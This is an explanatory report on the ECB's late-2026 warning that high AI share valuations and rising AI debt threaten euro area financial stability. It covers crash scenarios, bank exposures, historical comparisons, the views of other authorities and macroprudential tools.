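The links between banks and non-banks are significant but do not pose "acute" risks at present, according to a joint report by the ECB and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole (The Brussels Times, *EU banks face hidden risks from non-bank funding ties, report warns*). A few very large banks account for most of the links.

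Losses at funds probably spread to banks fastest through deposits. The €5 million in the example fund's cash reserve is most likely in a bank account. When the fund pays its departing investors, the money moves to their banks. The fund's bank loses a deposit and may need to replace it the same day, even though the banking system as a whole loses nothing. Funds also lend to banks overnight and buy bank bonds, and the ECB finds that banks are becoming more dependent on such money. The Review also predicts that banks' funding costs will rise as central banks withdraw liquidity, so a bank that lost deposits from funds might have to pay more to replace them than a few years earlier.

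Banks also lend to non-banks. The collapse of Archegos Capital Management, an American family investment firm, in March 2021 is a useful precedent for AI stocks because Archegos had made very large leveraged bets on a few media and technology companies. Several banks had financed these bets, and none knew how much the others had lent. When the shares fell and Archegos could not meet its margin calls, the banks rushed to sell the same shares. Collateral protects a lender only if the lender can sell it before the price falls too far, and the banks lost more than $10 billion in total, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

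Shared holdings spread losses even when a bank has no contract with a fund. If funds sell French government bonds or the bonds of European companies, prices fall for every bank that owns them. Banks can record many bonds at what they paid for them, so a temporary fall may never appear as a loss. But a bank that has to sell at the lower price must record the loss, as Silicon Valley Bank did in 2023.

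The Review also studies synthetic risk transfers, in which a bank keeps its loans but pays investors to cover part of the losses. A bank with €1 billion of company loans might get a private credit fund to cover the first €80 million of losses. The fund usually hands over the money at the start, so the bank would still be covered if the fund failed. The bank can then hold less capital and lend more. When the deal ends, a fund that has lost heavily on AI may not want another, and the bank would have to find more capital or lend less. This would take months or years and would affect borrowers with no connection to AI.

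### Why the ECB thinks banks could cope

Besides banks' small exposure to AI and their healthy finances, the ECB points out that they came through past shocks well, which it credits partly to the rules governments introduced after 2008. Bad loans were a record low 2.2% of lending in September 2026, Colliander reports, but that figure is a better guide to the past few years than to the next two. According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026), protections against system-wide risk are less developed for non-banks.

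A bank's main capital ratio compares its owners' money with its assets, counting riskier assets more heavily. The largest euro area banks had a ratio of about 16% in 2025, so for every €100 of assets measured this way, they could lose about €16 before depositors and lenders lost anything, although supervisors would step in long before that. In the 2025 stress test, which assumed a deep recession and large falls in share and property prices, the average ratio dropped to about 12%.

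Banks also have less exposure to private credit than insurers do, at €62.5 billion compared with €211 billion, according to Insurance Journal.

Liquidity rules address the risk of funds withdrawing their bank deposits fairly directly. Banks must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive thirty days of heavy withdrawals. For most deposits from financial firms, the rules assume that the firms withdraw everything except what they need for daily payments. In 2025 the largest euro area banks held nearly 1.6 times the liquid assets the rules require.

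These are averages, and the few very large banks that do most of the business with non-banks matter most. Good ratios don't guarantee that any one of them is safe. At the end of 2022, Credit Suisse had a capital ratio of 14.1% and almost one and a half times the required liquid assets. But clients had withdrawn more than 100 billion Swiss francs in the previous three months, and by March 2023 the bank could not survive without a rescue. Credit Suisse had been through years of losses and scandals, whereas the large euro area banks of 2026 are profitable and depositors have much less reason to doubt them.

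## What would a fall in AI stocks cost the euro area?

A fall in AI shares would probably cost the euro area a few tenths of a percent of its yearly output if companies could still borrow on normal terms. It could cost more than 2% if credit became much more expensive or another shock hit at the same time. In their August post, Andersson and colleagues expected a sharp correction to have "severe consequences" for the euro area. They did not put a figure on those consequences, but several other institutions have.

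### The published scenarios

The European Stability Mechanism (ESM), which lends to euro area governments in financial trouble, made the closest estimate for the region in *The euro area in a volatile world*. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* includes a similar exercise for the United Kingdom.

The other estimates are for the world economy. Two come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Its *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) summarises the earlier one, and 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026) reports the later one. 第一财经's *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* (2026) reports estimates by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and by analysts at Bloomberg.

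| Scenario | Fall in shares | Other assumptions | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | Moderate fall in AI shares | Tighter financial conditions | Global growth 0.4 points lower |
| ESM, mid-2026 | Almost 20% in the US, nearly 30% in the euro area | Long energy shock, dearer credit | Euro area output 2.4% lower by the end of 2027 |
| Bank of England, July 2026 | 45% in the US | Corporate bond spreads 3.5 points wider, weaker dollar | UK output 2.2% lower |
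| IMF, October 2026 | Stock market slump | Less US investment, weaker Asian exports and dollar | Global growth up to 1.3 points lower in 2028 |
| OECD, December 2026 | Further fall worldwide | High energy prices | Global growth 0.7 points lower in 2027 |
| Bloomberg, December 2026 | 20% in the US | Wider spreads, a pause in data centre investment | Global output 1.3% lower in the first year |

These scenarios are hypothetical. The IMF did not say which of its 2026 scenarios was most likely, and the OECD did not include its own in its main forecast.

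The figures look further apart than they are because some are for growth and others for the level of output. The OECD scenario also takes 0.6 points off growth in 2028, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OECD lifts 2026 global growth to 3.2%* (2026). World output would therefore end that year about 1.3% lower than otherwise, the same loss Bloomberg's analysts expect within a year.

The assumed fall in shares is a poor guide to the estimated cost. American shares fall less than half as far in the ESM's scenario as in the Bank of England's, yet the ESM's estimated loss of output is slightly larger. Its economists added a second shock, in which renewed conflict in the Middle East disrupts energy supplies until late 2026. Energy and geopolitics account for most of the loss that year, and American share prices add to it in 2027. The ESM also assumed that the ECB would not change interest rates in response.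 Its 2.4% is therefore too high as an estimate of the AI risk alone. The fall in shares in its scenario also begins with a jump in uncertainty about American policy, not with disappointment about AI.

Bank of England staff modelled such a disappointment and estimated how much each cause contributed to the loss. Lower share prices after a 45% crash account for about 36% of it, or 0.8 points of British output, and wider credit spreads for about 50%, or 1.1 points. The result is a reasonable rough guide to the euro area, whose stock markets also contain few AI companies, although euro area companies borrow more from banks and less from bond investors than British ones do.

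The IMF's estimate more than tripled in a year. The later scenario is harsher, but more expected investment was also at risk by then. According to the Bank of England, analysts in December 2025 expected the hyperscalers to invest less than $600 billion in 2028, and by the following summer they expected more than $1 trillion.

The same report compares the AI scenario with the Bank's 2024 and 2025 stress tests and finds that British banks have already shown they could survive a downturn of that size. The 2025 European stress test allows a similar comparison for the euro area. It assumed that output would fall by about 6% over three years, more than twice the loss the ESM estimates, and the largest banks came through with capital to spare. The ECB's May 2026 scenario for private credit offers little information about output because it covered losses at insurers and pension funds.

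### How a fall in shares would reach the economy

People who lose money on shares tend to spend less. The ESM calculates that a 25% fall in American shares would reduce the value of euro area equity funds by about 14%, because almost 45% of their money is in American shares and European shares would fall too. The funds held €6.1 trillion at the end of 2025, so they would lose about €850 billion. If households bore the whole loss and cut their yearly spending by 2 cents for each euro of it, the effect would be:

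€850 billion × 0.02 = €17 billion

Euro area output is about €16 trillion a year, so this is only about 0.1% of it.

The 2-cent estimate is uncertain. At 5 cents, towards the top of the usual estimates, the effect would be nearly 0.3% of output. The effect could also be close to zero, because most shares belong to well-off people who can draw on other savings, and many workers never look at what their pension fund owns. The €850 billion figure is also rough, because foreigners own a good part of the funds based in Ireland and Luxembourg, and euro area households also own shares directly.

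The same calculation gives a much larger figure for the United States, where shares are worth more than 230% of yearly output. A 20% fall would erase wealth equal to 46% of output. If Americans spent 2 cents less for each dollar lost, their spending would fall by about 0.9% of output. The actual drop would be somewhat smaller because foreigners own some of the shares. The ESM adds that wealthy shareholders now account for a larger part of American consumption than they used to.

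Euro area exporters could therefore lose more than euro area shareholders. Goods sold to the United States are worth roughly 3% of euro area output. If Americans bought a tenth less, the direct loss would be 0.3% of output, about three times the wealth effect, although exporters would also import fewer parts, which would offset some of it. A weaker dollar would also make European goods more expensive for Americans. In the ESM scenario, exports fall by almost 7% and consumption by about 1%, though the energy shock explains part of both declines.

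If data centres were cancelled, most of the damage would be outside Europe. According to 凤凰网, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that spending on American data centres and related infrastructure will average about 3.6% of American output a year until 2032. If half of it stopped, American spending would drop by about 1.8% of output. Much of that money goes to Asian chip makers, so they would share the loss. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, which gives some idea of how far they could fall. The euro area would lose orders for chip-making machines and electrical equipment, but it has no data centre boom of comparable size.

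Higher borrowing costs do the most damage in the Bank of England's analysis, and they affect companies with no connection to AI. For example, suppose a manufacturer has €100 million of debt and replaces a fifth of it each year. If lenders demand 3.5 percentage points more, it pays an extra €700,000 in the first year and €3.5 million a year once it has replaced all the debt. But it cuts investment immediately, because a new factory that returns 7% a year is worth building with money borrowed at 5%, but not at 8.5%.

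Confidence is the hardest channel to measure, because people lose it partly for the reasons above. The ESM's work on geopolitical shocks suggests that the effects can grow faster than the shock itself. When its economists doubled the size of the shock, investment fell six times as much and exports seven times as much. A stock market crash may not behave like a geopolitical shock, but if it does, a model fitted to ordinary bad months will underestimate the damage from a very large crash.

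### Why the 2008 recession was so much deeper

American shares fell by similar amounts in the last two long crashes, with very different results.

| | 2000–2002 | 2007–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the S&P 500 | 49% | 57% |
| Main borrowers | Telecoms companies | Home buyers, banks and investment vehicles |
| Banks | Mostly manageable losses | Several of the largest failed or needed government rescues |
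| Fall in American output | About 0.3% | About 4% |
| Euro area output | Grew slowly | Fell by more than 5% |

The dot-com crash was milder than the 2008 financial crisis, even though its initial losses were much larger. Investors in Nasdaq-listed companies lost about $5 trillion between 2000 and 2002, while early estimates of the losses on American subprime mortgages were around a tenth of that.

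The mortgage losses did more harm because they fell on banks with very little money of their own. In 2007 a large bank might have had €3 of its owners' money for every €100 of assets. If it lost €1, it had €2 left, which could support only about €67 of assets at the same ratio. Unless it found new investors, it had to sell assets or cut lending by about €32. A shareholder who loses the same €1 spends perhaps 2 cents less. The banks also relied on short-term loans, so they had no time to shrink gradually.

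There was also plenty of debt in 2000, because telecoms companies had borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars to lay cables. WorldCom's failure in July 2002 was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. But insurers, pension funds and other long-term investors held much of the debt, and banks had spread their own loans widely. The lenders lost money but kept lending to other borrowers. Borrowing by the companies at the centre of a boom is therefore not enough to cause a crisis like 2008. The risk also depends on whether their lenders have borrowed, and for how long.

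By that standard, the AI boom in late 2026 is closer to 2000. The main borrowers are large companies, most of them very profitable, and much of their debt has more than ten years to run. The hyperscalers accounted for 3% of investment-grade dollar bonds at the end of 2025, and the Bank of England judged that this modest debt had helped contain the immediate risk. Euro area banks also have about €6 of their owners' money for every €100 of assets, roughly twice as much as the bank in the example.

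The risk from debt is growing, though. The hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales will more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The OECD estimates that AI investment took 34% of private credit in 2025, up from 9% a year earlier. Hedge funds have borrowed much more to buy shares, and the banks that lend to them would share in any large losses. These debts are all far smaller than mortgage lending was in 2007, but the AI industry could be more indebted if a crash came in 2028 rather than 2026.

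The US stock market is already larger relative to yearly output than it was in 2000, when it was worth about 150% of output, so the United States is more exposed in that respect. A fall of about a third today would destroy as much wealth, relative to output, as the whole dot-com crash did.

### What the scenarios leave out

Bank of England staff assumed that US and UK government bond markets would keep working, and they acknowledge that the consequences could have been worse otherwise. The ESM did not quantify forced selling by funds and other non-banks. Bloomberg's analysts expect a loss larger than 1.3% if banks get into difficulty. Because of these omissions, the estimates are too low for a severe crisis.

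A separate ESM study gives some idea of what a bond shock would add. In five euro area countries where foreigners own a large share of government debt, a fall in demand equal to 1% of that debt raised the yield gap with Germany by about 0.3 percentage points. The effect faded after about six months. The study found no significant effect in four countries with fewer foreign investors. A brief rise of 0.3 points would be easy to bear, but a shock several times as large would not be if it came while companies were also paying more to borrow.

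Other omissions make the estimates too high. The ECB would probably cut interest rates after a fall in AI shares if inflation allowed it, but the ESM scenario excludes this. After the dot-com crash, the ECB lowered its main rate from 4.75% to 2% by mid-2003. Andersson and colleagues warn that there is "markedly less room" this time to cut rates or spend public money. Rate increases during 2026 have created a little more room for rate cuts. Households are fairly well placed to cope with a downturn because, on average, they have built up savings and spend a historically low share of their income on debt payments.

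The data centres would also still be there after a crash. Telecoms customers enjoyed cheap network capacity for years after the companies that had laid the cables went bankrupt. European businesses mostly buy AI services from American companies, so they could gain if new owners rented out computing power cheaply and the original investors bore the loss. But according to 第一财经, the OECD says higher financing costs could delay or cancel planned data centres, leaving less computing power for developing and using AI later.

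## Do other authorities agree, and how reliable are such warnings?

Most other financial authorities share the ECB's concern about AI. Like the ECB, several became more worried about debt during 2026. They differ more on how bad the damage could be and what to do about it. Central banks have a poor record of predicting when share prices will fall, but a somewhat better record of noticing when the financial system is weakening.

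### How the ECB's warning changed

AI moved quickly up the ECB's list of risks over three successive Reviews. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2025* (2025) opened with tariffs, and its *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026) opened with the war in the Middle East. AI valuations came first only in the November 2026 Review.

| Date | Main worry | What was new about AI |
|---|---|---|
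| November 2025 | Tariffs and trade | Profits might disappoint, but the biggest companies have little debt |
| May 2026 | War and energy | AI could ruin other companies' businesses, and a shock could reach bond markets |
| September 2026 | AI share prices | Investors' exposure is large and still growing |
| 16 November 2026 | AI and government debt | The money for AI increasingly comes from borrowing |
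| 18 November 2026 | AI valuations | Circular financing makes real demand hard to judge |

In November 2025 the ECB discussed AI mainly in terms of share prices. Luis de Guindos, then Vice-President, wrote in the Review's foreword that markets could turn suddenly if technology profits disappointed, and that non-banks would probably lose money because they owned so many American assets. But the ECB also thought that high profits and low debt explained the largest companies' valuations. In *Financial stability in the euro area*, a speech in Frankfurt on 17 November, De Guindos (2025) mentioned AI once and spent much longer on private credit and private equity.

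By May the war had overshadowed tariffs, and the Review's foreword did not mention AI valuations. The overview did discuss "AI disruption", the fear that AI would make existing businesses obsolete. This fear had driven down software companies' shares early in the year, and investors had tried to withdraw large sums from American private credit funds that lent to software and AI companies. These losses came from AI doing well. In 2025 the ECB had said that trouble at a few big technology companies could affect share markets and, increasingly, private ones. In May it added bond markets.

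Over the summer, officials talked about AI more generally. In a June speech in Venice, Lagarde said regulation could not stop AI but authorities could prepare for it (The Next Web, 2026). Reuters' *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) reported that AI came up in almost every conversation at the ECB's annual conference in Sintra, Portugal.

The ECB's economists called a correction in share prices likely in August, and President Lagarde called one entirely possible in September. The next day, Vujčić said on the ECB's podcast that investors had a lot of money in AI shares and were adding more, which made a repricing more dangerous, 中财网 (2026) reported. This point is more useful than another remark about high prices, because a 20% fall costs investors twice as much if they own twice as many shares.

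In Frankfurt on 16 November, two weeks after Dublin, Vujčić compared the risks with those of a year earlier. Colliander reports that he said the risks from AI and government bond markets had grown most. AI was no longer mainly a problem of expensive shares, because companies were also funding it with debt, investors' holdings were more concentrated, businesses were adopting AI faster and cyberattacks were becoming more common. Poslovni dnevnik's *Vujčić*, a Croatian news report, notes that de Guindos had warned about technology share prices at the same conference exactly a year before.

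Two days later, the Review listed debt among the ECB's main concerns, completing the bank's reversal on the issue. Euronews reported that the Review also drew parallels with the dot-com boom, whereas a year earlier the ECB had stressed the differences.

Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026) covered remarks on 20 November by Cornelia Holthausen, a senior ECB official, about several risks from rapid advances in technology. On 2 December, Vujčić told a conference on financial stability that the event "could hardly be more timely".

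The ECB's view of the banks changed much less. In June 2026 the banks had lending commitments of €24.3 billion to 165 important companies in the AI supply chain, of which about €11 billion was still undrawn, according to EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026). The figure leaves out some loans booked outside the euro area, but even twice the €24.3 billion would be less than 0.2% of euro area banks' assets of around €30 trillion.

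### What the Federal Reserve thinks

The US Federal Reserve published its own Financial Stability Report on 13 November. According to a Chinese report, *美联储重磅报告* (樊志菁, 2026), the Fed found that AI-related borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt in 2026 by October, about five times the 2023 total. AI's share of new investment-grade debt from non-financial companies had risen from under 6% to about 31%. The Fed still considered shares expensive, although the S&P 500's forward price-earnings ratio had fallen over the year as profits grew.

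Five days later the Fed published the minutes of its October interest-rate meeting. *美联储纪要鹰声大作* (李丹, 2026) reports that almost all the policymakers present discussed what would happen if AI investments disappointed investors, and that most noted AI debt was growing fast, much of it through complex and opaque arrangements. Only a few mentioned that AI risk is concentrated in a handful of companies, a point the ECB stresses.

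Fed staff still called the financial system resilient. Some policymakers were less sure, according to 财联社's *比加息更关键的纪要细节* (2026), because bank weaknesses can appear quickly even after a reassuring first assessment, and the Fed's data may not capture every exposure.

Many Fed policymakers also worry that building data centres causes inflation by using up scarce equipment, a concern to which the ECB gives less weight. Almost all of them thought they might have to raise interest rates further. Higher rates would also make AI debt more expensive and lower the value of AI shares, so the Fed could set off the repricing it fears. The ECB faces a milder version of this problem. It is also raising rates, but mainly because of energy prices, and it thinks optimism about AI partly offsets the energy shock.

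The Fed and the ECB are also considering different remedies. Several Fed policymakers said interest rates were the wrong tool for dealing with particular market movements. A few wanted banks to hold more capital, and a few discussed a special facility for buying bonds in a crisis. Beth Hammack, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, said any such purchases should be temporary. The ECB is concentrating on rules for investment funds and hedge funds.

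### Where the other authorities stand

The Bank of England has done the most to work out what an AI crash would do, and is fairly confident that British banks could cope. The IMF's estimate of the possible loss has grown over the past year. BIS economists called the risks moderate in January 2026 and have since paid more attention to off-balance-sheet debt.

Authorities also mean different things by AI risk. In June, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva warned that AI models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos "can be used to destroy the financial system", The Next Web reports. She was talking about attacks that use AI. A cyberattack and a fall in share prices could happen separately and would call for different preparations.

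The Fed asks outside experts which risks worry them most. In the autumn of 2026 they mentioned AI more often than anything else, but thought cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt could have the worst consequences. People may mention a risk often because they think it is likely, or simply because it is in the news.

The Central Bank of Ireland gave AI more prominence than the ECB did in the spring. On 27 May, its governor, Gabriel Makhlouf, warned about AI companies' growing use of debt and "circular deals" (Makhlouf, 2026, *Publication of the Financial Stability Review 2026:1*). The ECB published its own Review the same morning, but did not mention circular financing in the foreword until the November edition. Makhlouf said that banks in Ireland had little direct exposure to large American technology shares. To keep them resilient, he left the countercyclical capital buffer at 1.5%.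 Banks build up this extra capital in good times and can use it in bad ones, but the buffer does not cover investment funds, which hold much of Ireland's AI exposure.

Agreement among five or six authorities is weaker evidence than five or six independent judgments would be, because they use much the same market data, read one another's reports and meet several times a year. Makhlouf, for example, sat on the ECB's Governing Council. Their agreement shows that the concern is mainstream, but if they share a mistaken assumption, they will probably all be wrong.

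### Officials who were less worried

In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the IMF's chief economist, told Reuters that the AI boom might end like the dot-com boom but was unlikely to cause a systemic crisis, because companies were not paying for it with debt. Philip Jefferson, Vice Chair of the Federal Reserve, thought a repeat of the dot-com crash unlikely. He said in a speech the next month that AI companies had established profits and had borrowed little, though he added that this could change. Borrowing has since grown, and by the Fed's count, outstanding AI-related debt in public markets had passed $1.1 trillion by October 2026.

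Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, made an argument that relied less on low debt. She told Axios in October 2025 that even if AI was a bubble, it did not threaten financial stability, and the investment would leave something useful behind. Her point about usefulness still holds, since data centres will keep working even if their owners lose money. Whether a bubble would threaten financial stability now depends more on who lent to those owners.

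Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair in 2026, emphasises that AI could make the economy more productive. This could be true even if many AI investors lose money, so it does not really answer the ECB's warning. Gomes (2026), in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, agrees with Warsh about productivity but thinks the Fed should worry more about complex new ways of financing AI. His objection is hard to dismiss because the Fed itself reports that private lending makes total AI debt difficult to measure.

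### Greenspan's warning of 1996

The most famous central bank warning about share prices came in a speech on 5 December 1996. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high. Investors who sold after the speech missed more than three years of large gains. By March 2000 the S&P 500 had more than doubled, from about 744 to about 1,527, and the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, had almost quadrupled.

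Whether Greenspan was right depends on the date chosen to judge his warning, which looks better at the bottom of the crash. In October 2002 the S&P 500 was at about 777, only 4% above its level on the day of the speech, and the Nasdaq Composite was about 14% below it. Even with dividends, holding the S&P 500 over that period earned less than holding short-term government debt.

Greenspan also said in the speech that central bankers need not worry about a bubble if its collapse would not harm the wider economy. The 2001 recession was mild, so the harm to the economy, which was his main concern, was less than the phrase "irrational exuberance" suggested. He had no good way of knowing this in 1996, before the telecoms industry did much of its borrowing.

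Central banks have also been too calm. In an April 2007 report, the Bank of England judged the British financial system highly resilient. Five months later, depositors queued to withdraw their money from the mortgage lender Northern Rock. The Bank had described several weaknesses in the report that later mattered, including the risk that markets for complex debt would dry up, but it underestimated how severe the consequences would be.

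### How markets react to warnings

In *Central Bank Communication on Financial Stability*, Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2014) studied whether such warnings move share prices. They collected more than 1,000 financial stability reports, speeches and interviews from 37 central banks, covering 14 years from 1996. They used software to score how optimistic or pessimistic each text was, then compared share returns after its publication with the returns they would normally have expected.

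Reports had a significant effect on share prices that could last, and prices tended to swing less after a report. Speeches and interviews had little effect in calm times but a substantial one during the financial crisis that began in 2007, when investors badly wanted to know what central banks thought. In a companion paper from 2011, the same economists found that optimistic reports raised share prices, while pessimistic ones had no clear effect.

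If these results still hold, Vujčić's speech in Dublin was unlikely to move markets much, because there was no financial crisis at the time. The November Review had a better chance of moving them, but its pessimism on AI may have been mostly familiar to investors. The results apply imperfectly to the ECB's warning, which was mainly about shares listed in New York, because most of the central banks studied were commenting on their own country's financial system.

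Later research has examined whether such warnings contain useful information. In *Sentiment in Central Banks' Financial Stability Reports*, Correa, Garud and colleagues (2021) measured the tone of reports from 30 countries between 2005 and 2017, using a list of words chosen for financial stability. When negative words minus positive words, as a share of the text, rose by one percentage point, the probability of a later banking crisis rose by 29 percentage points. This large effect rests heavily on the crises around 2008. The findings are also more relevant to banks than to share prices, and the ECB was most reassuring about banks in 2026.

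Warnings can also change what ordinary savers do. *Toothless tiger with claws?* (Beutel, Metiu and Stockerl, 2021) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen participants read a central bank's warning about financial stability. They thought a crisis more likely and took less risk with their investments than the other participants. Because they were chosen at random, the warning clearly caused the difference. Outside an experiment, most savers never read a stability report, so the effect on markets is probably much smaller.

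### Share prices in November 2026

American shares were already falling when Vujčić spoke in Dublin on 2 November, and they kept falling for at least a few days afterwards. On 19 November, the day after the Review came out, 财联社 said markets had been under pressure for several weeks because of doubts about AI's prospects and the growing use of debt.

No one can reasonably attribute these movements to the ECB. The Fed published its minutes on the same day as the Review, with much the same message about AI debt and a clear hint of higher interest rates. Nvidia had reported its quarterly results the day before. Any of these could have moved AI shares, and the ECB's report was probably the least surprising, since Vujčić had already made its main points in two speeches.

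### Can a repeated warning be wrong?

The ECB described risks or weaknesses in the financial system as elevated in November 2025, May 2026 and November 2026. A central bank that always gives the same answer tells people little. If crashes happen in 10 years out of 100 and a central bank warns every year, it will have warned of every crash, but the chance of a crash after a warning is still 10%, the same as without one.

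Suppose another central bank warns in only 30 of those years, and 8 of the 10 crashes happen in them. The chance of a crash is 27% in a year with a warning (8/30) and about 3% in a year without one (2/70). This bank misses two crashes and raises 22 false alarms, yet its warnings are far more useful. The word "elevated" helps little if it never changes, so the ECB's warnings are useful for what the bank says in them about particular weaknesses, and those claims can be wrong.

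Some of the ECB's judgements from November 2025 now look mistaken. It was concerned that technology profits might disappoint, but in 2026 they grew faster than analysts had expected. It also thought that tariffs could damage banks' loans, but bad loans were at a record low the following September. An investor who sold American shares after de Guindos's speech missed a gain of roughly 10% by 5 November 2026, even after that autumn's fall. The ECB had also counted low debt among the big technology companies' strengths, but within a year they were borrowing at a record pace.

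Other claims have held up better. The ECB warned in 2025 that hedge funds could worsen a shock in European government bonds, and hedge funds joined the sell-off of French bonds in October 2026. It had also raised concerns about opaque private lending shortly before investors rushed to leave some American private credit funds. The ECB identified real weaknesses, but neither episode became a crisis, so they do not show that the weaknesses are as dangerous as it fears.

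The ECB can fairly reply that it identifies weaknesses and does not predict when they will cause a crisis, but it should also say what would count against its warning. The best test would be a large, sudden fall in AI shares. If funds met withdrawals without selling other assets in a hurry, and companies with no connection to AI could still borrow on normal terms, the ECB would have overestimated the danger. The warning can also be tested without a crash. If AI companies have slowed their borrowing by the next Review, due on 26 May 2027, the ECB should be willing to say that the risk has fallen.

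## What can the ECB and governments do about it?

The ECB can do very little about AI share prices. It does not supervise American technology companies, and American regulators and accounting bodies decide what those companies must disclose about their debts. The ECB also has no authority over most of the funds that own the shares. European authorities can try to limit the damage from a fall in prices, but they have much stronger powers over banks than over the non-banks that would take most of the losses.

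### Who is responsible for what

Macroprudential rules are meant to protect the financial system as a whole. An ordinary supervisor checks whether a single bank or fund is sound, while a macroprudential authority also considers what would happen if hundreds of sound firms all sold the same bonds in the same week. Several bodies share this work in the euro area.

| Body | Main powers | Main limits |
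|---|---|---|
| ECB | Supervises the largest banks and can raise the capital buffers that countries set | Cannot lower those buffers, limit mortgages or regulate funds |
| National authorities | Set bank buffers and mortgage limits, and supervise locally based funds | Have little control over funds based abroad |
| European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) | Issues warnings and recommendations across the EU | Cannot force anyone to follow them |
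| European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) | Coordinates national supervisors of funds and markets | Does not supervise most funds itself |

The ECB's President chairs the ESRB. Authorities that receive one of its recommendations must follow it or explain why not, and the Bundesbank's *A Decade of Macroprudential Policy* credits this system with helping to steer national decisions. But an authority that explains its refusal can still leave funds free to borrow too much.

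In his *Opening remarks* to a June conference in Dublin, the governor of Ireland's central bank pointed out that finance is global while authorities' powers are still largely national and limited to particular sectors (Makhlouf, 2026). He added that a rule for one part of the system can push risk into another, as happened when hedge funds took over some of the banks' bond trading after 2008.

### Capital buffers for banks

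Each country's authority sets its countercyclical capital buffer, the extra capital that banks build up in good times to use in bad ones. The buffer is a percentage of banks' assets, with riskier assets counted more heavily.

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of assets on this measure and must hold capital worth 11% of them. The authority adds a 1% buffer and normally gives the bank a year to comply. The bank retains some of its profits until it has €12 billion of capital, then loses €1 billion in a recession. With €11 billion of capital and a 12% requirement, it can support only about €92 billion of assets, so it has to cut lending by about €8 billion or find new investors. If the authority releases the buffer, which it can do immediately, the requirement returns to 11% and the bank doesn't have to cut lending.

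This works only if the buffer exists before the recession. Few countries had built one up by the spring of 2020, so euro area authorities released just over €20 billion, a small sum relative to the size of the banking system.

Authorities originally planned to raise the buffer when lending grew unusually fast compared with the economy. That signal would probably miss the AI boom, because American bond investors and private credit funds supply most of the debt. The buffer rate also depends on where the borrower is, so a French bank lending to an American data centre applies the American rate, which was zero through 2025. Many countries have therefore begun to build up the buffer without waiting for a lending boom.

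| Country | Countercyclical buffer | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| Croatia | 2% | 2.25% from 1 October 2027 |
| Netherlands | 2% (end of 2025) | – |
| Ireland | 1.5% | – |
| France | 1% (end of 2025) | – |
| Lithuania | 1% | 1.25% from 1 August 2027 |
| Germany | 0.75% (end of 2025) | – |

Some countries use a different buffer for the same purpose. Cyprus, for example, will introduce a 1% systemic risk buffer on 31 December 2026. Every country in the banking union, whose largest banks the ECB supervises, now has some kind of buffer it can release, EconoTimes reports.

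The November Review advises countries to keep these buffers. The ECB argues that the buffers are not holding back lending and that banks have not suffered the widespread losses that would justify releasing them. It gave the same advice a year earlier, according to Finadium. National authorities tightened their policies on average during 2025, according to Newsquawk's *European Systemic Risk Board's (ESRB) Annual report*. The ECB (2026) announced on 19 November that its own capital requirements for individual banks would stay broadly stable in 2027.

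Vujčić went further in Frankfurt on 2 December, in the ECB's *Effective macroprudential policy in an uncertain world* (2026). Borsa Italiana reports that he wants EU law to establish the principle of building up buffers early, which would make countries' policies more consistent. He also said authorities should adjust their measures only on "clear evidence" of a lasting change in systemic risk. That standard is sensible for lowering a buffer but less suitable for raising one, because banks have a year to comply and clear evidence may come too late.

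Critics of the system mostly object to its complexity. Eurofi's *Macroprudential framework review* (2025) summarises a conference where speakers complained that countries set buffers inconsistently and called for merging some of the buffers. Some speakers wanted the ESRB to coordinate. In December 2025, the ECB proposed combining the buffers into two, only one of which authorities could release. This would make the rules easier to understand without necessarily changing how much capital banks hold.

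### Limits on household borrowing

National authorities can also limit how much households borrow. In Ireland, a first-time buyer can normally borrow up to four times their yearly income and 90% of the home's value. A couple earning €80,000 a year could therefore borrow €320,000 with a deposit of at least €35,600. The income limit makes borrowers less likely to fall behind on payments, and the deposit protects the bank if they do.

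These limits don't restrict investment in AI shares, so a home buyer can meet them and still have a pension heavily invested in Nvidia. They would help if a fall in AI shares led to a recession, because fewer people who lost their jobs would owe more than their homes were worth. Vujčić wants countries to treat the limits as permanent, and the Review suggests that countries where house prices are rising quickly may need stricter ones.

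### The proposals for funds and other non-banks

Section 4.4 of the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2026* calls for a "macroprudential lens" across the rules for non-banks, to protect market liquidity in times of stress. Market liquidity means that investors can sell quickly without moving the price much. Fund supervisors have traditionally concentrated on a different goal, making sure that each fund treats its investors fairly.

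According to Morningstar, Vujčić proposed in his speech of 16 November that investment funds allow withdrawals only as fast as they can sell their assets, and that money market funds hold larger reserves of liquid assets. He also proposed that authorities consider limits on hedge funds' leverage or minimum haircuts on their repo borrowing.

One way to bring withdrawals into line with a fund's assets is to charge departing investors for the cost of selling. In the earlier example, a bond fund had 100 units worth €100 each but lost 5% when it sold bonds quickly. If 20 investors leave and each receives €95, the fund sells bonds valued at €2,000 to raise the €1,900 it owes them. The remaining 80 units are still worth €100 each, so nobody gains by leaving first. But the fund still sells €2,000 of bonds, which affects everyone else who owns them. A notice period of a month or two would do more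 to protect the market, because the manager could sell gradually or wait for new money to come in.

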